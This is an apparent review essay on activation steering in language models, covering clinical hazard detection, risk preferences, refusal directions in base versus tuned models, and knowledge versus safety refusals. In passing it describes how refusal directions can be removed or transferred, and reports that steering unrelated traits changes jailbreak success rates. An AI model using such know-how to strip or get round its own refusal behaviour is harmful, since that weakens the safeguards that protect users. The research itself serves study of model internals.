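Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether steering could make a model act on hazards it seemed to have detected. They used 400 short clinical cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, including 132 that contained a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The other 200 were real, de-identified messages from Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. Three physicians decided on the correct labels. The models assessed each case in free text, and a program searched their answers for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

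One of the two models, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, is tuned. It flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and 40 of the 256 benign cases (16%). A probe on its activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

The other was Steerling-8B, which routes its predictions through about 33,000 labeled concepts that a user can turn up or down. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes it as a base model without instruction tuning. However, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) lists FLAN, a collection of instruction examples, among its training sources, so the training data is contaminated. Steerling flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the benign cases, so its answers barely distinguished the two. The researchers trained their probes only on Qwen, so the study has no comparable measure of what Steerling represented.

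They then tried four ways of correcting missed hazards. In Steerling, they set 20 hazard-related concepts to fixed values. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder and held its 20 most hazard-related latents at the level typical of detected hazards, or at twice that level. The last two methods, also in Qwen, added a unit vector, multiplied by α, that pointed from the average missed hazard to the average detected one. One method added it at layer 22 and the other at layer 23.

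| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Random control: corrected, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts set to zero, Steerling (base) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 of 85, 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder latents, Qwen (tuned) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 79, 0 of 65 |
| Layer 22 vector, Qwen (tuned), α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none reported |
| Layer 22 vector, Qwen (tuned), α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
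| Layer 23 vector, Qwen (tuned), α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 of 79, 7 of 65 |
| Layer 23 vector, Qwen (tuned), α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not completed |

The Steerling row covers only the cases that the physician wrote. Of the settings tried for the hazard concepts, switching them off worked best, but switching off random concepts corrected more cases, so these corrections probably came from general disturbance. The autoencoder's result is hard to interpret because the researchers trained it on only 62,662 tokens and it averaged 1,455 active latents per token, far more than usual. The layer 23 vector had a specific effect at higher strengths. At α = 5, it produced a net gain of ten correct detections, while a random vector produced a net loss of six. Even at the highest strength, three quarters of the missed hazards remained undetected.

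Basu and colleagues describe a 53-point gap between Qwen's knowledge and its behavior, subtracting its 45% detection rate from the probe's 98.2% AUROC. These numbers measure different things, since a detection rate depends on a particular cutoff and AUROC doesn't. The phrase search used to count detections also missed many adequate answers, such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better search, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, or from 65 hazards to 105. About half of the 79 errors the researchers were trying to correct may therefore not have been errors. The steering vector may also partly separate two ways of phrasing good advice, which would make it less effective at correcting real mistakes.

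Some of the probe's apparent hazard recognition could also be recognition of writing style, because the physician's set supplied 92% of the hazards but only 27% of the benign cases. A probe that recognized only who had written a case would get an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe did considerably better, but it already scored 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing. The paper gives the probe's score only for all 400 cases together, which leaves open how much of it comes from style.

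If Qwen did detect most of the hazards internally, the result is also a problem for the argument from dormancy. Qwen had already gone through post-training. If the main function of post-training were to connect useful internal signals to a model's answers, it should have done so here, but Qwen still failed to flag a substantial share of the hazards.

### A taste for gambles

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) mainly studied Gemma 2 9B Instruct, a tuned model, though they write of steering a pretrained one. They repeated the main experiments on the tuned 2B version.

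To measure the model's preferences, they offered it two gambles at a time, each with some chance of winning $0, $50 or $100. They kept the gamble it chose, paired it with a new random one and repeated this for 3,000 choices. The method assumes that the model chooses gamble A over gamble B with probability

value of A / (value of A + value of B),

so a gamble with three times its rival's value wins 75% of the time. Under this assumption, the share of rounds in which a gamble survives is proportional to its value. The researchers then recorded the model's activations as it judged how appealing each gamble was, and fitted a regression that predicted the gamble's value from those activations. The regression weights became the steering vector.

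They compared this vector with two others. One came from the same regression, but used the model's stated maximum buying price for each gamble instead of its choices. The other was the difference in activations between words such as "danger" and "gamble" and words such as "safety" and "certainty". They scaled each vector to length 1 and multiplied it by values from −900 to 900.

The first test used four choices between a gamble and a sure amount, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. Some of the choices involved losses. Adding either of the two vectors derived from the model's responses to gambles made it choose the risky option more often, and subtracting either made it do so less often. The vector derived from words had little effect. So in this tuned model, a direction for the idea of danger differs from a direction for taking chances.

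The second test asked the model to rate 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and cheating on an exam, from 1 (not risky) to 7 (extremely risky). The vector derived from choices between gambles changed these ratings more than the other two did. So risk preference and the judgment of everyday risks may share some of their representation, even though a model could in principle have one without the other.

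In the third test, the model completed sentences about the same activities. After positive steering with the choice-based vector, its completion described stealing a cable connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than other kinds of theft. But the examples are mixed. With the vector based on willingness to pay, the completions described riding a motorcycle as "absolutely amazing" when the model was steered toward caution and "rewarding but risky" when it was steered toward risk.

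These experiments are weaker evidence of an internal preference than the consistent shifts suggest. The vectors changed choices most effectively at layers 39 to 41, close to the output, where a vector can act fairly directly on the words the model is about to write. In the sample test prompt, the risky gamble is option A. If it was always option A, a vector that favored the letter A would appear to increase risk-taking. The researchers compared their vectors with each other but do not report a comparison with random vectors of the same strength.

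Fine-tuning can also make a model prefer risky options, and a 2025 experiment on Gemma 3 12B, again in its tuned version, found that a very simple change to the model can be enough. Researchers used 288 multiple-choice questions with a risky and a safe option, for example a meme certain to get 100 likes or one that would get either 1,000 or none. They trained one copy of the model to choose the risky options and another to choose the safe ones. With small adapters on every layer, the models reached about 97% accuracy on held-out questions. An adapter on a single middle layer worked about as well. The trained models also described their risk tolerance in line with their new behavior, without being trained to do so.

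To find out what the adapter at layer 22 had learned, the researchers ran a passage about poetry through the cautious model with and without the adapter. At each of about 90 tokens, they calculated the difference between the layer's two outputs. Apart from the first token, the differences all pointed in nearly the same direction. The adapter was adding almost the same vector everywhere, even to text unrelated to risk. That vector was closest to output words such as "cautious" and "reduction", and furthest from words such as "thrilling".

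The researchers then removed the adapter and trained only a vector, which did even better on held-out questions. Its cosine similarity to the first vector was only about 0.5, so more than one direction can produce the same preference.

A constant vector can make a model prefer safe options on every question, but recognizing harm requires a signal that differs between harmful and harmless inputs. A constant vector can't supply that signal, although it can change how later layers respond to it. The experiment therefore supports the idea that tuning can work by adding a constant vector, but it doesn't support the idea that the model already had a preference for risk after pretraining.

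### How much of the premise holds for risk

For harm recognition, the premise holds in a limited form. Probes on base models from several families separate harmful from harmless requests better than a word-based classifier does, and probes can read moral distinctions from early in the pretraining of OLMo 2. The evidence that a harmfulness direction changes a model's judgment comes only from tuned models, and none of these studies tested whether the base versions have the same direction.

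Base models can plausibly recognize hazards, but this is largely untested. A model trained on medical forums and case reports would predict that text better if it represented which symptoms lead people to call an ambulance. The clinical study included only one base model, and its answers barely separated hazards from benign cases. However, the model had to follow a triage instruction without instruction tuning, so its answers may underestimate what it represented.

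A base model may represent how much risk a particular character would accept without having a stable risk preference of its own. It continues text by both cautious and reckless writers, and it should predict different choices for each. Post-training makes one character the default, which could then give the model a consistent preference for risk or for safety.

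## Refusal in models that were never safety-tuned

A base model could recognize a harmful request without having any tendency to refuse it. Arditi and colleagues studied the refusal direction, the difference in means that makes tuned models refuse when researchers add it. In an appendix, they asked whether safety tuning creates this direction or uses one the base model already has.

They ran four tuned models and their base versions on 128 harmful and harmless instructions, put a line break after each instruction and recorded the residual stream there. The tuned models first received the opening part of their chat template, while the base models received only the instruction. At each layer, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the recorded state x and the tuned model's refusal direction r:

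cosine similarity = (x · r) / (length of x × length of r)

A cosine similarity of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. In both base and tuned models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction already exists in the base model and that safety tuning repurposes it for refusal.

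This evidence comes only from reading the base models' internal states, because the researchers did not steer the models. The refusal direction is also a difference between harmful and harmless instructions, so part of it may represent harm itself, which Zhao and colleagues found to be distinct from refusal in tuned models. A base model that represented harm but had no tendency to refuse could still produce states similar to r on harmful instructions. Arditi and colleagues assumed that base models do not refuse harmful requests, but other researchers found later in 2024 that some do.

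### Three base models that refuse

Those researchers gave 100 harmful requests to base Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and to a tuned version of each (Vicuna 7B for LLaMA 1). On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the tuned models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing indiscriminately.

The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". This method misses refusals with unusual wording and wrongly includes responses that apologize and then comply, so they also checked responses by reading them. The models always wrote their most likely next token, which can exaggerate the difference between two models. If tuning raised the probability of refusing a request from 45% to 55%, the recorded response could change from an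 answer to a refusal.

The prompt also affects how often a base model refuses, because the model predicts how the named speaker would reply. A criminal's accomplice would presumably refuse less often than an assistant, and all three base models saw the request as a turn in a dialogue where an assistant spoke next. Base Qwen worked with its tuned version's chat template. Base Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given its own template, so the researchers changed the speaker label from "model" to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA 1, they removed Vicuna's usual description of a helpful and polite assistant so that the base model would not pick up the behavior from the prompt. They warned against reading much into the exact refusal rates, because small edits to the prompt can change a base model's output considerably.

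They then computed a refusal direction from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, once in each base model and once in its tuned version, and steered the base models with both directions at an adjustable strength. Steering raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, close to the tuned models' 90%, but also made them refuse harmless requests. The tuned model's direction worked in the base model (backward transfer), and the responses usually differed only slightly from those produced with the base model's own direction.

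Refusal only partly fits the definition of a dormant representation in this setting. The base models refused about half of the harmful requests without steering, so whatever produces refusals already had a substantial effect on their output. For Qwen and Gemma, the researchers concluded that post-training reinforces a mechanism the base model already uses.

### How pure is a base model?

Critics replied that Qwen and Gemma may have learned to refuse from unusual pretraining data. The developers of Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, used earlier Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. They also mixed in "high-quality multi-task instruction data", which they describe as similar to previous Qwen models. This suggests that Qwen 1.5 also saw instruction data in pretraining. Base Qwen also handles the chat template easily, which supports the same conclusion because ordinary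 web pages rarely contain the template's markers.

Gemma 2 raises a different concern because its developers filtered the pretraining data to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Filtering can make refusals more likely without adding any. Suppose a corpus contains 100 replies to harmful requests, of which 70 comply and 30 decline. If a filter removes 60 of the compliant replies, 10 remain alongside the 30 refusals, and the share of refusals rises from 30% to 75%. A model trained on the filtered text would learn that people usually decline such requests.

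Both models still learned from this data by predicting the next token, which the critics did not dispute. The Qwen and Gemma results are therefore evidence that a model can refuse without preference training or reinforcement learning. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary human writing is enough to produce refusal. The argument from dormancy depends on this second claim to attribute refusal to pretraining rather than to early safety work.

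LLaMA 1 is a better test of whether refusals come from ChatGPT output in the training data, because its web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers estimate that other sources, such as code and books, make up less than 10% of the training mixture. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. A separate group found that base Llama 2 7B, whose data ends in September 2022, also refuses harmful requests.

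The researchers also tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public text collection from 2020. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the two speakers as user and assistant. It refused all of them when the researchers added Vicuna's two-sentence introduction, which describes an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" and does not mention safety. Without a matching figure for harmless requests, it is unclear how much of the increase depended on the requests being harmful. Pythia also often wrote nonsense under the plain prompt, which counts as a failure to refuse.

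A base model can therefore refuse some harmful requests without having been trained on chatbot transcripts. Transcripts may still affect how often it refuses and in what style, although more recent data does not guarantee frequent refusals. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) found that base Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, refused only 21% of harmful requests. It used a different set of instructions, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 48%. The question will be harder to settle for newer models, since some projects now deliberately add refusals or safety reflections to pretraining data, as *Safety Pretraining* (2025) and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describe.

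### Refusals that plead inability

Refusals from Vicuna, the tuned version of LLaMA 1, were long and moralizing, while those from the base model were often short and blunt. Steering base LLaMA 1 with its own refusal direction often made it turn down harmless requests, with responses saying that it did not understand them or was not capable of helping. The researchers called these "incompetent refusals", and Pythia also produced a number of them.

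In a hypothetical case, a tuned model asked to forge a doctor's note might refuse because of the harm, replying that forgery is illegal and could hurt someone. An incompetent refusal would be "Sorry, I don't know how to do that," which declines without mentioning harm.

One of the researchers later suggested that such replies are very common online. People who ask for technical help on a forum often get an apology from someone who can't help, so a model trained on forums should predict that reply to a difficult or unusual request. This could explain why Pythia and LLaMA 1 refuse even though neither was trained on ChatGPT output.

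It also raises a problem for the 48% figure. Many harmful requests are hard to answer, since most people don't know how to write malware or forge a passport. A base model might decline them because the typical person couldn't help, without using any representation of harm. The low refusal rate on harmless requests doesn't rule this out, because the harmless instructions in such tests tend to be easy, such as one that asks for three benefits of yoga. A fairer comparison would use equally specialized harmless requests, such as how to calibrate an industrial laser. If base models declined those just as often, their refusals would be closer to knowledge refusals than to safety refusals.

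Counting refusal phrases cannot distinguish inability from moral objection. The list that Du and colleagues used includes "I can't", "I am unable to" and "I don't", so "I don't know how to do that" counts as a refusal just as a moral objection does.

Vicuna's refusal direction also induced refusals in base LLaMA 1, so the base model could already turn that direction into some kind of refusal. But experiments that remove refusal suggest that a single direction accounts for it in base Qwen and Gemma but not in base LLaMA 1. The researchers thought post-training may have given LLaMA 1 additional or different refusal mechanisms. They could not attribute this difference to LLaMA 1's cleaner data, because the model is also less capable than the newer ones and sometimes just repeats the instruction.

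### What carries over from base to tuned models

Du and colleagues compared refusal with three other things a base model might pass on to its tuned version: where it stores facts, how it represents truth, and how it regulates confidence. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using the base version of each, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and the fully tuned Instruct version.

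To locate stored facts, researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the model's internal state from the true statement into its processing of the false one, at one layer and one token at a time, and measured how far this moved its answer from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". The layers and tokens where copying had the most effect were almost the same before and after post-training. Across seven sets of statements, the maps of this effect for base Llama and Llama Instruct had a correlation of at least 0.98.

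Du and colleagues then copied states between models. States from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. The researchers conclude that the tuned model can still use the base model's representations of facts and has also developed new ones that the base model can't use.

The difference in mean activations between true and false statements gave very similar truth directions in the base and tuned models. Probes were built from these directions using five sets of statements and tested on a sixth, with each of the six sets held out once. On Llama Instruct's activations, the base model's probe was 81% to 99% accurate, depending on the set, and always within four percentage points of the accuracy of Instruct's own probe.

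They also tested whether the base direction could change the tuned model's answers. The prompt gave four solved examples, then a new statement for the model to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", then for false statements

intervention effect = (D after steering − D before) / (1 − D before).

An effect of 1 means steering moved the model all the way to "TRUE", and 0 means steering had no effect. For example, if D rises from −0.8 to 0.8, the effect is 1.6/1.8, or 0.89. A mirrored formula applies to steering true statements toward "FALSE". In Llama Instruct, the base direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90 on the six sets, and Instruct's own direction had effects of 0.62 to 0.88. Results for Mistral were similar.

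This is unusually clear forward transfer, because the base direction detects a property in the tuned model and changes that model's answers as effectively as the tuned model's own direction does. It supports the argument from dormancy in the case of truth, at least when the model only has to choose between two labels. Truth differs from uncertainty, though, and a direction that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in China" does not necessarily indicate that the model is unsure when Napoleon's cook was born.

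Du and colleagues studied confidence by examining entropy neurons, the last-layer units that scale the model's token scores up or down together. They took the quarter of the last layer's neurons with the largest output weights, then picked the ten with the least direct effect on which token scores highest. In five comparisons between a base model and a tuned version, including one with Llama 2 7B, eight to ten of the ten neurons were the same. This overlap is very unlikely to be chance, because a layer contains thousands of neurons. The shared neurons' weights had also barely changed.

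Du and colleagues infer that entropy neurons can't explain why base and tuned models differ in confidence, but they compared the neurons' weights and not how active the neurons are. Post-training could leave a neuron's output weights unchanged and still change the earlier layers that activate it. Their result indicates only that post-training did not create a new set of these neurons.

### The refusal direction mostly fails to carry over

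The results for refusal were different. Du and colleagues computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, choosing the most effective layer and token position for each model. In the Llama family, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions from both tuned versions. Du and colleagues then added the directions to each model while it answered 100 harmless requests. The table gives the share of those requests that each model refused.

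| Model being steered | No steering | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1% | 59% | (the same) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 2% | 75% | 9% |

The base direction had almost no effect in Llama Instruct, and forward transfer was also weak in Qwen and Gemma. Adding Llama Instruct's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, so a general resistance to steering does not explain the difference between it and the other Llama models.

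Llama's base direction came from the prompt's fourth-to-last token and Instruct's came from the last, so the two might differ partly because they were taken from different positions. But this cannot be the main explanation for all three families, because the base and tuned directions in Qwen and Gemma came from the same layer and position. Qwen's two versions also used the same chat template.

The 85% for the fine-tuned Llama is odd because the base direction induced more refusals in this model than in the base model itself. Du and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves a model generally prone to refusing, so that almost any push toward refusal is enough, and that Instruct's later preference training may have reduced this tendency. This explanation is plausible but hard to test with these models, because the fine-tuned version is not an earlier stage of Llama Instruct. It comes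 from Tülu 3, a separate project that started from the same base model, so the two differ in their fine-tuning data as well as in preference training.

Two teams independently tuned the Tülu model and Llama Instruct from the same base model, yet the refusal direction from the Tülu model made Llama Instruct refuse 98% of harmless requests. The two models' refusal signals were nearly interchangeable in this test. The base model may have made one solution easy to learn, or both teams' training data may have contained similar refusals, many of them in the style of ChatGPT.

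### Forward and backward transfer together

The two studies transferred refusal directions opposite ways between base and tuned models, so their results can look contradictory. In the experiment on three base models, the tuned model's direction worked in the base model, which appears to show that refusal was already there. Du and colleagues found that the base model's direction mostly fails in the tuned model, and they conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. Both studies used Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, so a difference between models is not needed to explain the results.

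An invented model shows how both can be true. Its residual stream has two coordinates, one for the topic of a request and one for a signal to decline. Harmless requests average (0, 0), and in the base model harmful requests average (8, 1). The base model's "refusal direction", which is the difference between these averages, therefore mostly represents topic and only weakly represents the signal to decline. In the tuned models, the difference is (0, 3), because post-training has strengthened the signal and the measurement comes from a position where the topic no longer matters. The cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.12.

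Suppose each model refuses when the second coordinate is above a threshold:

| Invented model | Refuses above | With the base direction added | With the tuned direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.9 | 1, often refuses | 3, refuses |
| Fine-tuned only | 0.5 | 1, usually refuses | 3, refuses |
| Fully tuned | 2 | 1, answers | 3, refuses |

Individual requests vary around these averages, so the base model refuses only some harmful requests without steering. Backward transfer works because the base model's later layers already respond to the signal in the tuned direction. Forward transfer fails in the fully tuned model because the base direction contains too little of that signal, but it works in the fine-tuned model, which has a lower threshold.

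On this account, post-training changed the model considerably but built on a signal that the base model could already use. The strength of steering also matters. The researchers who tested three base models could adjust how much of a direction they added, while Du and colleagues added each direction at its measured length. In the invented model, tripling the base direction would raise the second coordinate to 3 and make the fully tuned model refuse. Some of the failure of forward transfer could therefore come from steering too weakly, although the steering was clearly strong enough for the fine-tuned Llama.

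A tuned direction could also make a base model refuse by promoting openings such as "I'm sorry", which any model trained on human text can continue. The base model would then already be able to write a refusal, but the internal signal that determines when to write one would come from post-training. Successful backward transfer shows that the base model can respond to the direction, but not that it produces anything similar on its own. The low similarity between the base and tuned directions in Llama is a reason to doubt that it does.

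In Gemma 2, the base model's representations seem to affect knowledge refusals more than safety refusals. Ferrando and colleagues found latents for unfamiliar names in the base model that strongly affected knowledge refusals in the tuned model. For safety refusals in Gemma 2 9B, the base model's refusal direction raised refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 9%. Ferrando and colleagues steered much more strongly, which may explain part of the difference. But their latents also represent something about the input, while a refusal direction is closer to the response. Post-training may keep a base model's representations of the input and change more of how the model turns them into a response.

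### Do knowledge refusals and safety refusals share a component?

LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals suggest that refusing for lack of ability and refusing because of harm may have something in common inside a model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of refusal directly, but only in tuned models.

The study's dataset has 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question calls for a knowledge refusal, another calls for a safety refusal, and each of these is paired with a control that the model should answer. For example, in the template "How can I find the phone number for …?", a made-up company would call for a knowledge refusal and a private individual for a safety refusal, while a real company and a public office could serve as controls. Because the wording is so similar, a difference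 in activations is less likely to come from topic or style.

The researchers used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They also trained a copy of each, first to decline questions beyond its knowledge and then to decline harmful ones, so that both kinds of refusal had a known source. For each kind, they averaged the difference between the refused questions and their controls at the last token of the prompt.

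The two resulting directions were similar. At the layer where they agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part along the line midway between the two and a part at right angles to it. With both directions scaled to length 1, the shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39. These figures sound like further evidence, but they follow from the cosine similarity c by simple geometry:

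shared part = √((1 + c)/2), specific part = √((1 − c)/2).

With c = 0.75, the two lengths are 0.94 and 0.35. Any two vectors with this similarity would give the same result, whatever they represented.

The way the researchers chose their questions also makes some overlap between the directions likely. They kept only the sets on which all six models refused both questions that called for a refusal and answered both controls. At the last token before the response, each direction therefore separates prompts that lead to a refusal from prompts that lead to an answer. Part of what the directions share could be preparation for writing "I'm sorry", which would be a real shared component but little evidence about whether the models detect missing knowledge and harm in similar ways.

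Probes transferred well from safety refusals to knowledge refusals, but poorly in the other direction. Probes trained to separate safety refusals from their controls also separated knowledge refusals from theirs, with 80% to 86% accuracy. In Llama, they were slightly more accurate on knowledge refusals (85%) than on safety refusals (82%). Probes trained on knowledge refusals were 95% to 96% accurate on new examples of the same kind, but only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%.

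Son and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as a sign that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals depend more on a later assessment of whether the question is answerable. A simpler possibility is that a probe trained on knowledge refusals reaches high accuracy by detecting unfamiliar names, since many of those questions mention something that does not exist. This would not help it detect safety refusals, because the safety questions ask about real things. A probe trained on safety refusals would lack this shortcut, so it might learn the more general signal.

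Knowledge refusals and safety refusals differed mostly in the last layers. When the researchers converted the final-layer directions into token scores, the direction shared by both kinds promoted words such as "sorry" and "regret". The contrast between the two kinds associated "presently" with knowledge refusals, and "illegal" and "privacy" with safety refusals. Son and colleagues therefore propose that a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it. The timing is less certain than the word associations because their measure of when the two kinds diverge uses unscaled differences between activations. These differences tend to grow as successive layers add to the residual stream, so some of the late divergence may reflect that growth.

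Steering gave some support to the idea of a shared commitment. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the control questions, with a large effect in the further-trained Llama and a small one in Gemma. In one example, adding the part specific to knowledge refusals led to explanations about missing information, while adding the part specific to safety refusals led to explanations about safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a wider range of refusals, where strengthening any of the refusal-related directions tested made the model refuse more often.

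If base models have the same shared component, incompetent refusals would be easy to explain. The model would commit to declining and then give the reason most common in its pretraining text, which is usually inability. Safety tuning would then mainly need to connect harmful requests to that commitment more reliably and teach the model a different reason. This remains a conjecture because Son and colleagues did not test any base models. A good test would be to run their matched questions on Pythia or LLaMA 1 in a dialogue format. The controls would show whether the base model declines more often when a request is harmful or only when the typical person would not know the answer.

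## Does steering reveal a dormant feature or create the behaviour?

When researchers add a direction d to a model's activations and the model starts to hedge, it may already have had a dormant tendency to hedge, but steering can also change a model's wording for other reasons. Researchers need a separate control for each of these other reasons. The argument from dormancy depends on inferring a dormant tendency from the effect of steering. Its second premise is that a base model's representations of uncertainty and risk have little effect in assistant-like settings, and its third is that steering along them yields hedging or refusal.

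### Other reasons why steering might work

A steering direction taken from a tuned model may contain something that post-training added, as with refusal directions transferred from a tuned model back to its base model. The control is to compute the direction from the base model's own activations. The texts used to compute it also matter, because a base model given an assistant's transcripts will represent their contents, including the assistant's habits.

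The steering vector may also be far larger than anything the model normally encounters. Suppose a researcher adds a vector that is at right angles to the residual stream vector and twice as long, roughly the size that Ferrando and colleagues used. The sum is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 times as long as the original. The next normalization step scales it back down, which leaves the original content at about 45% of its usual strength. Later layers then receive a weaker representation of the text, and that loss could cause the model to hedge.

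The α needed also depends on the model. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of verb tense and aspect, effective values ranged from 5 to 25 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 100 to 250 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, probably because Qwen's activations are larger.

A dose curve, which gives the rate of hedging at several steering strengths, is more informative than the rate at a single strength. It is most useful when researchers draw separate curves for questions the model should be sure about and questions it should not. In the earlier toy model, adding d raises the first coordinate by 1.6, and the model hedges when that coordinate exceeds 3. The coordinate averages 1.8 for uncertain sentences and 0.2 for certain ones. A second toy model has the same threshold but does not represent uncertainty, so the coordinate averages 1.0 for both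 kinds of sentence.

| α | First model, uncertain | First model, certain | Second model, uncertain | Second model, certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6, no hedge | 1.0, no hedge | 1.8, no hedge | 1.8, no hedge |
| 1 | 3.4, hedge | 1.8, no hedge | 2.6, no hedge | 2.6, no hedge |
| 1.5 | 4.2, hedge | 2.6, no hedge | 3.4, hedge | 3.4, hedge |
| 2 | 5.0, hedge | 3.4, hedge | 4.2, hedge | 4.2, hedge |

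At α = 2, both models hedge on every sentence, so testing only this steering strength would not distinguish them. At lower strengths, only the first model hedges selectively. The vector is the same for every sentence, so any selectivity must come from the model.

Another possibility is that d merely promotes certain words. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) computed vectors for instructions such as "do not use the word *step*". Converted into token scores, these vectors promoted the forbidden word, so adding them would have made the model more likely to use it. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) also had this problem with a vector for explaining things by analogy. At high steering strengths the word "Imagine" overwhelmed the output, and Xu had to remove that word's direction from the vector.

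Converting a vector into token scores can miss indirect effects, because later layers may produce a stock phrase from a vector whose scores show no sign of it. A stricter check is to use a prompt where the same concept should lead to different words. Zhao and colleagues did this by asking the model whether a request was harmful, so that a model that judged it harmful had to answer "Certainly" instead of refusing.

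Any large push might also have a similar effect, so researchers compare d with random vectors of the same length. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors for particular languages averaged 65.87 on math problems in 12 languages, compared with 62.43 for random vectors of the same length. The language vectors did better in 10 of the 12 languages, though the margin was small. In the clinical hazard study, changing random concepts corrected more missed hazards than changing hazard-related ones.

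Finally, steering can affect tasks unrelated to the target behavior. For example, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering for traits other than safety raised the success rate of jailbreak attacks by up to 57% or lowered it by up to 50%, depending on the trait. They attribute this to overlap with the activations behind refusal.

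Steering can also fail when the model does have the representation. A difference-in-means vector averages the activation differences between contrasting examples, and those differences may point in conflicting directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that when the differences agree less, vectors have weaker effects and push behaviour the wrong way on more inputs. A weak result in a base model could therefore mean that the examples used to compute the vector were poor.

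### Instruction vectors from a tuned model

Stolfo, who also led the study of entropy neurons, worked with Balachandran and others on vectors for instructions about format, such as answering in lowercase or in JSON, a data format. They computed a difference in means between requests with and without the instruction, and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction u. They then set the dose separately at each token:

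c = average of x·u when the instruction is present − current value of x·u.

If the average along u with the instruction is 6 and the current token is at 2, the intervention adds 4 units of u. If the token is already at 7, it subtracts 1. The intervention therefore never pushes the state past that average along u, which addresses much of the concern about steering too strongly.

In four tuned models that received no written instruction, steering raised the share of correctly formatted answers from about 10% to about 30%. The researchers then steered base Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using vectors from each base model and from its tuned version. The tuned vectors improved formatting in both base models. In the 2B model they worked better than the base model's own vectors, whether or not the prompt contained the instruction. A conciseness vector from tuned Gemma 2 9B also shortened the base version's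 answers, and stronger steering shortened them more.

This result supports only part of the dormancy claim. Base Gemma could evidently respond to the tuned model's signal, and its ability to write lowercase text or JSON must have come from pretraining data, which contains plenty of both. But the 2B base model's own vectors performed worse, which suggests that it represented the instruction less clearly. A base model may treat "answer in lowercase" as text to continue rather than as a command. Post-training would then have clarified a signal that the base model could already act on, and the same may be true of safety refusals.

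### A vector found without examples of the behavior

The strongest evidence that steering can bring out an unused ability in a base model concerns arithmetic. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, used no tuned model and no examples of the behavior they eventually found. They added a vector v at an early layer and adjusted it by gradient ascent to

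maximize the change in activations at a later layer, with the length of v fixed.

Different random starting points lead to different vectors. The idea is that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length probably points along a direction that the later layers use.

They trained 32 such vectors on base Qwen 1.8B with a single prompt, which showed one solved problem and then asked for the product of two new sums. The solved problem had a = 6 + 2 and b = 3 + 7, and gave the product, 80, without any working. Seven of the 32 vectors made the model write out its steps, and one of those seven raised accuracy on new problems of the same form from 11% to 63%. When random vectors of the same length changed the output at all, they mostly just rephrased the answer. The length had to be chosen carefully, because a vector that was too short had little effect and one that was too long turned the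 text into gibberish.

The vector was the same for every problem, so it could not have contained the answers, and the base model must have done the additions and multiplications itself. This is much better evidence of an existing ability than a rise in refusals would be, because a constant vector can produce "I'm sorry" on every prompt.

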